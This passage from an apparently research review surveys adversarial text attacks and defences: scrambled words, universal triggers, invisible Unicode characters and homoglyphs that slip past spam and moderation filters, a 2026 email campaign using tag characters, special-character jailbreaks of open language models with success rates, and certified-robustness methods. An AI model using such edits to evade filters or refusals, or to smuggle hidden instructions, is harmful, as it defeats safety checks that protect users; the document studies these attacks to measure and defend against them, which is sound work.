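People and models differ less than they did when most of the attacks appeared. *Word Form Matters* (2025) reports that advanced language models, like people, can recover the meaning of words with scrambled letters. The models rely mainly on the form of the word, which they process through particular attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between tokens. Their attention patterns stayed stable as the scrambling increased, whereas human readers turn to the context when the form of the word is not enough. Attention patterns alone can't show that a model needs those heads; an experimenter would have to disable the heads and find that the model recovered fewer words.

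*Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) changed the training instead. It compared three versions of BERT, trained on normal text, on text with the inner letters of each word reordered, and on text with all the letters of each word reordered. The models trained on scrambled text performed nearly as well as the one trained on normal text. Reordering the inner letters preserved most of the information, and further training could narrow the remaining gap. Reordering all the letters permanently removed some information.

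Part of the reason is that two English words rarely have the same first letter, last letter and inner letters. "Trial" and "trail" become indistinguishable if the order of the inner letters is lost, but the paper found that such pairs are uncommon in the British National Corpus, a large collection of written and spoken English, and that context usually shows which word is meant. The experiment varied the training text, so it is causal evidence that BERT has trouble with jumbled words largely because it has seldom seen them, rather than because its design prevents it from learning them.

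A model that reads scrambled text well on average can still be vulnerable to attack, because an attacker searches for a version that the model misreads instead of scrambling words at random. If a model misreads only one misspelling in 1,000, a program that tries 1,000 of them will on average find one. Good results on scrambled text do suggest that the search will take longer.

### Shortcuts, rare words and geometry

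Three explanations have been popular for why models fail on text that people read easily. All three could be true at once, and different kinds of evidence support them.

The simplest explanation is that models learn shortcuts, patterns that predict the label in a dataset but have little to do with the task. In the sentence-pair datasets that Wallace and colleagues attacked, crowd workers had written each second sentence to fit a requested label. An easy way to contradict "A man is playing a guitar" is to write that nobody is playing one, so a model can do well by treating "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. If a model does this, adding the word should ruin its accuracy on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and do much less harm on real contradictions, and the triggers had this effect.

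If adding a word changes a model's answer, this shows that the word caused the change, but not that the model learned the association from an imbalance in its training data. Testing that would require training the same model on a balanced collection and checking whether the trigger still changed the answer. Shortcuts also explain the effect of triggers better than they explain the effect of synonym swaps, since it is hard to see why "spotless" would be a sign of a bad film.

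Word rarity may fill that gap. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, a neutral word that occurs in three training reviews has a one in eight chance of appearing only in negative ones. An attacker with 50 such words can expect about six to look like signs of a bad review by chance, and the search will find them. Common words occur too often for chance to mislead the classifier so badly. Pretraining on general text exposes models such as BERT to these rare words, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

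Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) found in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* that attacks tended to replace words with less frequent ones. This tendency was consistent enough that they could often detect an attack by replacing rare words with more common ones of similar meaning and checking whether the classifier's confidence changed. This intervention doesn't isolate the effect of frequency, because it also changes the word and sometimes restores the original. Common words also tend to have rarer synonyms, so even harmless substitutions would lower the average frequency. A fairer test would compare substitutes that fool the classifier with equally rare ones that do not.

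People are sensitive to word frequency too, but a rare word slows them by a fraction of a second, whereas it can change a classifier's answer. In Agrawal and colleagues' lexical decision task, frequency was the best single predictor of how quickly people recognised a word. They took longer over MALICE than over MUSIC, but still responded correctly to 96% of the words.

The geometric explanation concerns the triggers that made GPT-2 produce racist text. *Why Do Universal Adversarial Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* proposes that such a trigger, although it looks like gibberish, has an internal representation close to those of the abusive texts that the search used as its target. To test this, the paper ran ten groups of sentences through the model, averaged the last layer's 768-number vectors across tokens, and compressed the averages into fewer dimensions. The trigger and its variants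 lay closer to the target texts and other racist sentences than to sentences on neutral topics. This pattern held for a range of settings and for as many as 250 dimensions.

The trigger lies close to racist text, but that does not show that the closeness makes it work. The trigger contains the name of a racial group, which might be enough to bring it near sentences about race, although it lay farther from positive sentences about racial groups than from racist ones. Triggers for two other topics, opposition to vaccines and belief in a flat Earth, lay close to sentences on both sides, and the text they produced also took both sides. The positions of those triggers seem to reflect the subject but not the opinion.

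The paper's changes to the trigger are better evidence of cause, though not direct evidence about geometry. Of the 24 possible orders of the trigger's four words, only six led to coherent racist output, and in five of those the group's name came last. When the name was replaced with each of 100 random English words, five led to problematic text. Word order and the last word therefore both matter, at least for this trigger on OPT-350M, a small 2022 model that the paper used for these tests instead of GPT-2.

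In *The Shape of Vulnerability*, Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) studied loops and holes in maps of which tokens a model attends to. In models from BERT to DistilGPT, these features differed enough between adversarial and clean inputs to tell the two apart. This could help detect an attack, but it does not show why the attack succeeded. The adversarial inputs were attempts to inject code or to make a model underperform, which are quite different from edits that preserve meaning.

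### What one added word does inside a model

In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested language models' answers and studied their internals. They asked seven models 900 questions on school science, arithmetic and academic subjects, then asked the questions again with one word added at the end. The added word was polite, irrelevant (such as "banana") or insulting. A person would notice a stray "banana" and answer the question anyway.

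In the main test the models had to answer with a single token. As a check, Shimgekar and colleagues repeated it with answers of any length. These are the results for irrelevant words:

| Model | One token, question alone | One token, word added | Free answer, question alone | Free answer, word added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7% | 60.3% | 76.2% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 45.9% | 79.4% | 77.7% |
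| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.9% | 30.4% | 38.2% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.7% | 25.1% | 39.1% | 38.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.0% | 19.5% | 30.8% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.4% | 15.7% | 13.3% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.1% | 10.0% | 18.0% | 17.8% |

Every model did worse when limited to one-token answers, and the drop was statistically significant for all but the smallest Llama. When the models could answer freely, only Gemini and the larger Qwen model did significantly worse, and Gemini's drop was less than two percentage points.

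The single-token rule probably accounts for much of the damage. Gemini's accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 82% to 53% when an irrelevant word followed the question, while GPT-5-nano's stayed at about 95%. The word's position also mattered, since strong insults cut Gemini's overall accuracy by about a fifth when they came last but by only 2% when they came mid-question. A word just before the answer may disturb how the model begins its reply without affecting how it understands the question. In six of the seven models, irrelevant words did more damage than mild insults.

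Shimgekar and colleagues built attribution graphs for three small open models to see what changed inside them. The method replaces parts of a network with a more readable approximation made of features that each tend to respond to something recognisable, such as the word "please". The graph shows how active each feature is and how much it influences the final answer. They called the quarter of features whose activity varied least across the added words "core" and the quarter whose activity varied most "variant".

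On the science questions, an irrelevant word raised the average activity of variant features from 0.051 to 0.130 and their influence from 0.86 to 1.32. The influence of core features fell from 3.40 to 2.52, though not by a statistically significant amount, and was still about twice that of variant features. But on the questions about academic subjects, irrelevant words made variant features less influential.

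Some of this follows from the method. Features that Shimgekar and colleagues selected because their activity varied will naturally show large changes in activity, and adding "banana" predictably activates a feature for bananas. Influence is a better test because it played no part in the selection, and the contrast in influence was much smaller. Across the three collections, influence changed by an average of 49% for variant features, 45% for features chosen at random and 40% for core ones.

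The graphs also match the accuracy results poorly. Of the three models with graphs, only Gemma lost a significant share of its accuracy. The small Llama did not, and Qwen3 1.7B was not among the seven models in the accuracy test. The internal shifts and the wrong answers may have a common cause, or the shifts may just reflect the extra word in the prompt.

An experimenter could suppress the variant features while a model reads the edited question to test whether they cause the errors. If this restored the right answers, and suppressing other features did not, it would show that the variant features caused the errors. Shimgekar and colleagues suggest such interventions for future research and warn against treating their graphs as definitive causal explanations.

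## Tests and observations of filters in use

Researchers ran most of the attacks described so far against models on their own computers. With filters in use, it also matters whether the altered text reaches them intact and whether they also check who sent it. Much of the evidence about such filters concerns edits that change the character codes but leave the letters looking the same on the screen.

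### How two strings can look the same

Unicode is the standard that assigns a number, called a code point, to every character. In *Data interference*, Di Cristofaro (2025) describes how a computer displays text by converting the stored bits into code points and using a font to supply a shape, or glyph, for each character. Most fonts draw the Latin letter "a" (U+0061) and the Cyrillic letter "а" (U+0430) alike, so people reading the glyphs see the same letter, but a classifier working from the code points receives two different characters.

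Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, sorted the edits that exploit this gap into four kinds:

- Invisible characters have a code point but no visible shape. Many have ordinary uses. The zero-width joiner, for example, combines several emoji into one, so that a single picture of a woman juggling can consist of five code points.
- Homoglyphs are different characters with the same or nearly the same shape. Google Translate rendered "paypal" correctly in Russian, but with a Cyrillic "а" in the word it gave the Russian for "father".
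- Reordering controls exist because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left. They can make digits stored as 4321 appear on the screen as 1234. A reader of one test sentence saw an instruction to send money to account 1234, and the French translation named account 4321.
- Deletion controls, such as the backspace character, remove a neighbouring character from the display but leave it in the stored text. They are harder to use, because copying a text usually leaves the deleted characters behind. The attacker has to submit the codes directly.

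### Tests of the four kinds in 2021

Boucher and colleagues ran the first systematic test of all four kinds. Two months earlier, *Fall of Giants* (2021) had tested only invisible characters and identified 24 that an attacker could use.

The attack in *Bad Characters* needs only a model's outputs. It starts with 32 random sets of edits, combines them over up to ten rounds and keeps whichever sets do the most damage. Boucher and colleagues allowed one to five edits per text and attacked eight models, three of them commercial services. The tasks were translation, toxicity detection, recognising names, recognising emotions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

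Boucher and colleagues found that every model they tested was vulnerable to at least three of four kinds of edit: invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions. In one example, a toxicity classifier's score for an abusive sentence fell from 96.8% to 8.2%. Across 250 toxic sentences, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions reduced the performance of IBM's toxicity classifier by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect on it, or on the models for names and emotions. The researchers think the software that splits text into tokens probably discarded these characters. If so, this protection may have been unintended.

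Some of the other success rates need adjusting because they include cases that could count as successes without any edits. In the test on pairs of sentences, the attacker tried to force each of the three possible answers in turn and succeeded 80.0% of the time with five edits. Hiding the model's confidence scores made almost no difference (79.6%). One of the three answers was correct, so an attacker who changed nothing would have succeeded about 33% of the time. If the attack always succeeded when the target was the correct answer, it succeeded on about 70% of the wrong ones. The success rate for recognising names was 90.2%, but an attack counted as successful if the model gave the target label to any token, and a sentence could already contain a name with that label.

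With ten edits per text, the invisible attacks worked about as well as older attacks that misspell or replace words. But readers can't see the invisible edits, so an attacker can keep adding them without making the text harder to read. Boucher and colleagues also found that a Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, while the same phrase with 250 invisible characters returned none.

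### Messages sent to real phones

An invisible edit is useful only if it reaches the filter intact. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, sent altered text messages from one phone to an iPhone and an Android phone, over SMS and its newer replacement, RCS. Invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact on both phones. Reordering did not work, because the sending app corrupted the control character before sending the message.

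They then tested three apps that filter spam on the recipient's phone. They sent the messages from a new SIM card with no history, so that the apps could not rely on the sender's reputation. The table gives the share of spam messages that each app detected:

| App | Unaltered | Words replaced | Spaces inserted | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 89.6% | 72.5% | 47.3% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
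| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 68.6% | 51.4% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 72.2% | 54.8% | 46.3% | 40.4% |

The first column shows how often each filter missed the original messages, which helps separate the effect of the edits from the filters' existing errors. Mezo missed 10.4% of the originals and 58.8% of the messages with homoglyphs. If it still missed all the spam it had missed before, the homoglyphs got (89.6 − 41.2) / 89.6, or 54%, of the previously detected spam past the filter. The equivalent figures for SMS Shield and VeroSMS are 46% and 49%.

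Putting visible spaces inside words did nearly as much damage as adding invisible characters, so a spammer who doesn't mind a clumsy message gains only a little from hiding the edit. Replacing words, the method studied in most of the research, did the least damage.

Salman and colleagues also report that reordering cut detection to between 32% and 37%. That result is hard to interpret because reordered messages could not reach a phone intact in their own delivery test.

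Some filters miss so much ordinary spam that an attacker has little need to alter it. Salman and colleagues tested three online services designed for email or general text. Spam Hunter detected 14.6% of unaltered spam messages and OOPSpam detected 31.3%. Plino detected 83.4%, but it also flagged 65% of legitimate messages.

### The campaign that split "funding"

Spammers were using invisible characters before researchers tested them systematically. Boucher and colleagues cite a 2018 discussion among developers of the SpamAssassin filter about such characters in blackmail emails. *Fall of Giants* describes phishing emails from the same year that hid them inside malicious web addresses to get past Microsoft's filters.

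The best-documented case is a campaign that Microsoft reported in 2026. Microsoft's researchers had written a rule to detect "ASCII smuggling", which means hiding instructions to an AI assistant in characters that people cannot see. The rule checked for Unicode's tag characters. These are invisible copies of the basic letters, digits and punctuation, which Unicode created to label languages and has largely abandoned.

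The rule matched about 21,000 emails on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Microsoft's researchers examined a sample and found offers of business loans and credit, with no hidden instructions. The sender had put a single invisible character inside words that a filter might look for. A recipient saw "funding", but a program searching for that word read "fun", a tag character and "ding". The extra character can also change the tokens that a classifier receives.

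Volume peaked at 2.37 million emails on 26 February. TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word*, a news report on the campaign, notes that Microsoft also gives 11 February as the peak. The dates need not conflict, because the earlier one comes from a chart covering only about a week on either side of the start. The emails almost stopped every weekend, which suggests scheduled bulk sending. Weekday volume had fallen by roughly 80% by late March and dropped sharply again after 15 May.

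About 150 web domains with names made from words such as "capital", "boost" and "funding" accounted for most of the emails. The sender used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service, so the emails came from servers with a good reputation. The wider campaign began before the tag characters appeared and continued after they disappeared.

Microsoft says that protections not dependent on the tag characters flagged over 99% of the messages. These protections included checks on senders and links, spam and phishing classifiers, and software that reads the text from a picture of the message.

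The evidence shows that someone used an invisible edit on a very large scale and that Microsoft's protections as a whole flagged almost all of the emails. This does not establish TNW's conclusion that the evasion failed, because without the edit the protections might have flagged a higher share of the same emails or exactly the same share. To measure how much the edit helped, one would need to know that share.

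The sender's behaviour also doesn't show whether the trick worked. The sender may have kept using it for three months because it worked, or only because keeping it took no effort. It may then have been dropped because it had stopped working, or because the sender was changing several things at once. Microsoft's figures also cover only the email its own systems handled, and other providers' filters may have done better or worse.

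### Normalisation

Microsoft's main advice is to normalise text before searching it, which means removing invisible characters and converting variants of a letter to one standard form. A filter can then find "funding" even if someone has put an invisible tag character between "fun" and "ding".

Unicode's own rules handle part of this. Di Cristofaro explains that Unicode defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent characters should always look and behave the same, as with "é" stored as one character or as "e" followed by an accent. Compatibility-equivalent characters have the same abstract meaning but look different, such as an ordinary "A" and the mathematical double-struck "𝔸".

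Neither kind covers the Latin and Cyrillic "a", because they are letters of different alphabets. A filter needs a separate table of look-alikes to convert one to the other. Unicode publishes lists of such characters, but Boucher and colleagues call a complete mapping a daunting task because the standard is so large.

Normalisation can remove information that matters. Without zero-width joiners, some emoji split into several separate ones. Replacing every Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one with its Latin counterpart would corrupt Russian text, though a filter could limit the replacement to words that mix the two alphabets. A filter can also normalise a copy of the message for checking and deliver the original unchanged.

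Another option is to treat the invisible characters themselves as suspicious, but this caused false alarms at Microsoft. The first version of its rule matched every email that contained a tag character, including legitimate emails with the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales. Each of these emoji consists of a plain flag followed by tag characters that spell out a region, such as "gbwls" for Wales. After Microsoft excluded the three flags, most of the remaining matches before the campaign came from security systems, mailbox providers and researchers. Stripping the tag characters would not have caused these alarms and would only have turned the three flags into plain ones in the filter's copy of the email.

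A more general defence is to turn the text into a picture and read it back with optical character recognition (OCR), which recovers roughly what a person would see. In Boucher and colleagues' translation test, this stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs. It also lowered the quality score for translations of ordinary text by 6.2%, because OCR sometimes misread unaltered words.

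### Older attacks on thirteen moderation systems

Online platforms use moderation systems to detect abuse, threats and other harmful content. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) tried three older attacks on thirteen such systems, using 249 harmful sentences of up to ten words each. The attacks were DeepWordBug and TextBugger, which mostly alter characters, and a version of TextFooler labelled "homoglyph".

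The share of altered sentences that escaped detection ranged from 5.2% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 62.6% on ShieldGemma 2B, a small open model from Google. These figures include sentences that the systems would have missed without the alterations. Yang and colleagues also report how often ten of the thirteen systems detected the unaltered sentences in five categories: hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm and insults. All ten had their lowest detection rate on insults.

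| System | Unaltered, missed in best category | Unaltered insults missed | Missed after the older attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25.0% | 55.1% | 37.8–38.2% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 11.4% | 39.1% | 32.9–33.7% |
| Perspective API | 5.6% | 38.4% | 32.4–32.8% |
| Enkrypt AI | 2.8% | 34.8% | 24.9–26.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2.3% | 25.4% | 21.9–23.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 24.6% | 18.9–21.7% |
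| OpenAI's moderation model | 2.8% | 22.5% | 18.5–19.3% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 2.8% | 21.7% | 16.9–18.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 10.9% | 7.6–10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.0% | 8.0% | 5.2–7.6% |

For all ten systems, the share of sentences missed after an attack fell within the range of ordinary misses. The three attacks also gave almost the same result on any one system, although they alter text in different ways. This is what one would expect if the system already missed most of the "successful" sentences before they were altered.

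If a system misses 30% of unaltered sentences and 33% of altered ones, the attack got 3 of every 70 previously detected sentences past the system, or about 4%. Reporting 33% as the attack's success rate would make it look about eight times as effective as it was.

The table has no overall figure for unaltered sentences, so it doesn't show the exact effect for each system. For ShieldGemma 2B's 62.6%, it has no baseline at all. The larger ShieldGemma model missed between a quarter and just over half of the unaltered sentences, depending on the category, so ordinary errors probably account for much of the 2B model's 62.6% too.

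Yang and colleagues also tested their own method, which changes how harmful text looks. They report that the filters missed most of the altered text, while readers recognised the content in 80% of cases on average. As in the surveys described earlier, the 250 readers knew what to look for, which probably raised that figure.

### Special characters and refusals

A chatbot can act as its own filter by refusing harmful requests. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models* (Sarabamoun, 2025) tested whether unusual characters weaken those refusals. The study altered ten harmful prompts in 15 ways and made more than 2,800 attempts on seven open models. An attempt succeeded if the model broke its safety rules or followed the attacker's instructions despite them.

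| Model | Invisible and control characters | Homoglyphs | Split or rearranged words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 52% | 42% | 44% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 92% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 84% | 80% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 28% | 26% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 82% | 86% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 56% | 56% | 72% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4% | 10% | 32% |

A fourth group of attacks encoded the prompt, for example as hexadecimal numbers, and had some of the highest success rates. Few people could read such a prompt, so these attacks do not preserve meaning for human readers.

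Size did not predict how well a model resisted the edits. Among the DeepSeek models, the one with 8 billion parameters did better against invisible characters and homoglyphs than the one with 32 billion. Sarabamoun suggests that differences in training matter more than size, but the experiment did not vary the training.

The reported results include no success rate for the ten prompts in their original form. If Mistral would have answered most of them anyway, the homoglyphs contributed little to its 92% success rate. The confidence intervals, about four percentage points either way, are also too narrow because they were calculated as if the roughly 400 attempts per model were independent, when all of them came from the same ten prompts.

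Scoring may have added further errors, because a program classified many of the answers by keywords. If a model misread the prompt and wrote something irrelevant, its answer might contain no words of refusal, and the program could count it as a success. The study is better evidence that the models differ than that special characters caused the failures.

### Chinese characters rebuilt from their parts

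A writer can alter the shape of a word in more ways in Chinese, because many characters combine simpler ones. The character 加 ("add") consists of 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"). A writer can split it into two separate characters, 力口, which *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls decomposition. The paper calls the use of look-alikes from another script, such as the Japanese カ and ロ, cross-script substitution.

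Wang and colleagues applied both methods to 980 Chinese texts, some harmful and some not. In each text they marked the words that the correct label depended on. They then changed only those words, only the words around them, or both. They had twelve language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, label every version and compared each label with the one the same model gave the original.

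Wang and colleagues showed two people 572 altered characters without any context to check that readers could still recognise them. The readers named the original character in 99.13% of cases. The researchers had already removed any substitution that seemed hard to recognise, so this figure doesn't apply to every possible substitution of this kind.

Across 176,916 comparisons, the share of harmful texts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points after the changes, and the share of other texts they wrongly labelled as harmful rose by 4.7 points. The changes therefore did more than make harmful texts look innocent. Some models may have taken the strange writing itself as a sign of abuse.

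Overall accuracy fell by 5.0 points, but the models changed a much larger share of their answers. They kept only 75.7% of their correct decisions on the original texts. In a smaller, balanced set of 157 texts, about 65% of the original decisions were correct. If the same was true of the whole collection, the models went from right to wrong on about 16% of texts and from wrong to right on about 11%. Many of the changed answers therefore look like instability on borderline cases. People also found these cases hard, and two annotators' chance-corrected agreement on the labels was only 0.33 before they reconciled their differences.

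In the experiment, changing only the surrounding words, which should not affect the label, left 81.6% of the correct decisions in place. Changing only the important words left 77.3%, and changing both left 68.3%. Disguising the important words did more harm, but much of the disruption came from strange characters anywhere in the text.

Showing the models a picture of the text did not solve the problem. With text input, the models kept 83.6% of correct decisions after decomposition and 76.2% after cross-script substitution. With pictures, the ten models that accept images kept 78.1% and 80.7%. Pictures seem to help with cross-script substitution, but after decomposition the model still has to work out that two separate shapes belong to one character. Warning the models about disguised characters raised the figures by only one to one and a half points.

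### Comparing real campaigns with laboratory tests

Microsoft's report and the laboratory tests measure different things. Microsoft counted emails from a real sender trying to reach real people, but it had no unaltered copies to compare them with. Wang and colleagues had the original of every altered text, but they chose the edits themselves, and nobody knows how often people write Chinese abuse in these ways.

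Observers are also more likely to notice tricks that leave an obvious trace. Microsoft found the campaign because tag characters are very rare in ordinary email. Replacing "funding" with a synonym would not have triggered the rule. The lack of a similar report about word substitution is therefore weak evidence that spammers don't use it.

The campaign supports the view that real attackers prefer simple methods. In the emails Microsoft examined, the sender used one invisible character in words that anyone could guess a filter might check. The emails show no sign of the searches researchers use to find the most damaging edit for each text.

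The phone apps missed more than half of the altered spam, while Microsoft flagged over 99% of the altered emails. The main reason is probably that Salman and colleagues deliberately removed all information about the sender, which several of Microsoft's protections rely on. Those protections can still detect a suspicious domain when an invisible edit fools a text classifier.

A high overall detection rate can hide a large effect from an edit. Suppose an email system has a text classifier that performs as well as Mezo, and other checks that miss 1% of phishing emails regardless of what the classifier does. Without homoglyphs, the classifier misses 10.4% of phishing emails, so about 0.10% get past both the classifier and the other checks. With homoglyphs, the classifier misses 58.8%, so about 0.59% get past both. The system flags more than 99% of phishing emails in either case, but almost six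 times as many get through with homoglyphs.

Microsoft could measure the effect by running the same emails through its filters with and without the tag characters. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that it had tested the technique on its own moderation system and that altered and unaltered messages received the same verdicts, but its statement includes no figures.

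## Mathematical guarantees and tests of defences

A filter that withstands every attack in a test may still fail against another, because practical attacks try only a small share of the possible texts.

A defence can also make attacks fail without correcting the classifier's mistakes. Li and colleagues tested one called SAFER, which classifies many randomly reworded copies of a text and combines the results. Under TextFooler's attack, a BERT news classifier labelled 31.8% of texts correctly when they averaged the copies' scores, and 78.6% when they used the copies' most common label. Accuracy on unaltered news was 94.3% either way. They attribute the difference to the copies' tendency to receive almost unanimous labels, so that changing one word seldom changes the result and TextFooler has no information about which words to try. An attack designed to work from labels alone might have done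 better.

A robustness certificate is a proof that no edit from a stated set can change a model's answer on a given input. It also covers future attacks, as long as they use only edits from that set.

### Too many versions to check

The simplest method of proof would be to classify every permitted version of a text. A ten-word sentence with five options per word, counting the original, has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 versions. A computer that classified 1,000 versions a second would need almost three hours for that one sentence.

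Checking every version is infeasible for longer texts. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) counted how many versions of each IMDB film review their substitution rules allowed. The median review had 10³¹ versions, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 300 trillion years.

### Interval bounds

Jia and colleagues instead calculated the range of results that all the versions could produce, using a method called interval bound propagation. Take a toy classifier that gives each word a score, adds the scores and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. In a three-word review, suppose the permitted substitutes for each word have scores in the ranges [0.4, 0.9], [−0.1, 0.2] and [0.3, 0.5]. The lowest possible total is

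0.4 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6.

Every version is therefore positive, and the label is certified. Adding a fourth word with the range [−0.8, 0.1] lowers the minimum to −0.2, so the label is no longer certified. For the ten-word sentence, this method needs 50 word scores instead of 9.8 million classifications.

If the toy classifier loses its certificate, an attack exists, because an attacker could choose the lowest-scoring substitute at every position. A neural network can lose its certificate even when no attack exists, because the calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones.

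Some of the extra width comes from the embeddings. The toy model used earlier to explain HotFlip had words at (1.0, 0.2), (0.4, 0.9) and (1.2, 0.1). Interval bounds enclose them in a box, with the first number between 0.4 and 1.2 and the second between 0.1 and 0.9. If the network adds the two numbers, the three words give 1.2, 1.3 and 1.3, but the box allows anything from 0.5 to 2.1. Both extremes are at corners of the box where there is no word.

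Each layer of the network can widen the ranges further, because the method treats numbers as independent even when they come from the same word. For example, a number minus itself is always 0, but if the number can be anything from 0 to 1, the method treats its two appearances separately and gets a range from −1 to 1. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges grow exponentially with a network's depth and that the method gave no usable result for BERT.

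Jia and colleagues kept the ranges narrow by training networks to reduce the upper bound on the worst-case error as well as the ordinary error. The networks also learned to rearrange the embeddings so that boxes fitted them better. These are the results for a convolutional network on 1,000 film reviews:

| Training | Correct under a genetic attack | Certified correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
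| With randomly altered copies added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The share of reviews that a network gets right in every permitted version must lie between the figures in the two columns. Those figures differ by less than one percentage point for the network trained with interval bounds. For the one trained with altered copies, the share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%.

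The guarantee reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long, but certifying 1,000 reviews took only 5 seconds, compared with over three hours for the genetic attack.

### Random rewrites and a vote

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) describes a way to certify models such as BERT without looking inside them. The method, a form of randomised smoothing, replaces every word in a text with a random choice from a set of up to 100 related words. It classifies many such rewrites and returns the most common label, and the certificate applies to this vote rather than to the original classifier.

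An attacker's edit can shift the vote only to a limited extent, because the original word and its substitute lead to many of the same rewrites. Suppose an attacker changes "film" to "movie", and the two words' sets share 95 of their 100 members. Then at most 5% of the vote can change. For several words, the largest possible shift is

1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R,

where R is the number of words the attacker may change and each q is the smallest overlap between a word's set and that of any permitted substitute. An attacker can take votes from the winning label and give them to the runner-up, so the certificate requires the winner's lead to be more than twice this shift.

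Suppose the right label gets 90% of the votes and the only other label gets 10%. If the attacker can change two words with overlaps of 95%, the shift is at most 9.75 percentage points and the right label keeps at least 80%. With ten such words, the shift could reach 40.1 points and the right label could fall to 49.9%, so there is no certificate.

Reviews of 200 words can still get certificates because many of the words do not weaken the guarantee. Some have no listed synonyms. Others belong to small groups of linked synonyms that all share the same set, so their overlap is 100%.

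Ye and colleagues certified BERT's classifications of 87.35% of film reviews against an attacker who could replace every word with a listed synonym. The TextFooler attack had cut undefended BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. On Amazon reviews, the method of Ye and colleagues certified only 24.92% with a convolutional network, but this was still more than the 14.00% certified by the interval method of Jia and colleagues.

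The results depend heavily on the size of the sets. With the same kind of network on film reviews, sets of 20 words gave 88.5% accuracy on unaltered text and 65.6% certified accuracy. Sets of 100 gave 88.1% and 81.2%, and sets of 1,000 gave 67.5% and 65.1%. Larger sets overlap more, but they also include less suitable words, which makes the rewrites harder to classify.

The sets draw on chains of synonyms, which can connect words with opposite meanings. When Jia and colleagues linked every word to its neighbours, and those to their neighbours, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* attributes the fall in SAFER's ordinary accuracy, from 96% to 82% when its settings favoured robustness, to such links.

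That paper also shows why certified accuracies are hard to compare. It presents its 76.45% on IMDB as much higher than the results of rival methods, including SAFER, but Ye and colleagues had reported 87.35% for SAFER two years earlier. The tests probably used different models or lists of substitutes.

SAFER also needs more computation for every prediction, since it has to classify many rewrites. Li and colleagues used 16 per film review and 100 per news story. Because SAFER estimates the vote from a sample, its certificates have a small chance of being wrong, such as 1%, which the user chooses.

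### Certificates for character edits

Interval bounds cannot handle inserted or deleted letters, because they assume that a text has a fixed length. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, instead limit how much a single edit can matter. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Write m for the margin, the right label's score minus the highest wrong one, and G for the most that one edit can change it. The label is then safe against

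⌊m / G⌋

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. If m is 2.5 and G is 1, two edits can lower the margin to no less than 0.5, but a third might make it negative. Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculate G by multiplying together limits for each layer of the network, and they train the network to keep G at 1.

The method needs only one run of the classifier to certify a text, making it at least 10,000 times faster than earlier methods. In news topic classification, it certified 38.80% of articles against one edit and 13.93% against two. These are few edits compared with the HotFlip attack, which changed about eight characters in a typical article. The method covers convolutional networks but not BERT.

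Random deletion can extend certificates to larger models. *CERT-ED* (2024) and its successor, described by Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, delete random tokens from a text, classify what remains and take a vote over many repetitions. If the method deletes 90% of tokens and an attacker has replaced one, that token disappears in 90% of the repetitions and the remaining text is the same as if there had been no attack. At most 10% of the vote can change. For r replaced tokens, the limit is

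1 − 0.9ʳ.

If the right label has 90% of a two-way vote, it is safe against four replacements, because they can shift at most 34% of the vote and the label keeps its majority. Five replacements can shift 41%, which is enough to overturn the result. The same reasoning covers inserted and deleted tokens.

Deleting 90% of the words leaves the classifier with about 20 words of a 200-word review but only one word of a ten-word sentence. Huang and colleagues therefore let the deletion rate depend on the length of the text. They report that this increased the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude, with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. For a 200-token text with a vocabulary of 30,000, that amounts to only about five more edits, because each additional replacement allowed multiplies the number of possible texts by around a million.

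### Certificates for large language models

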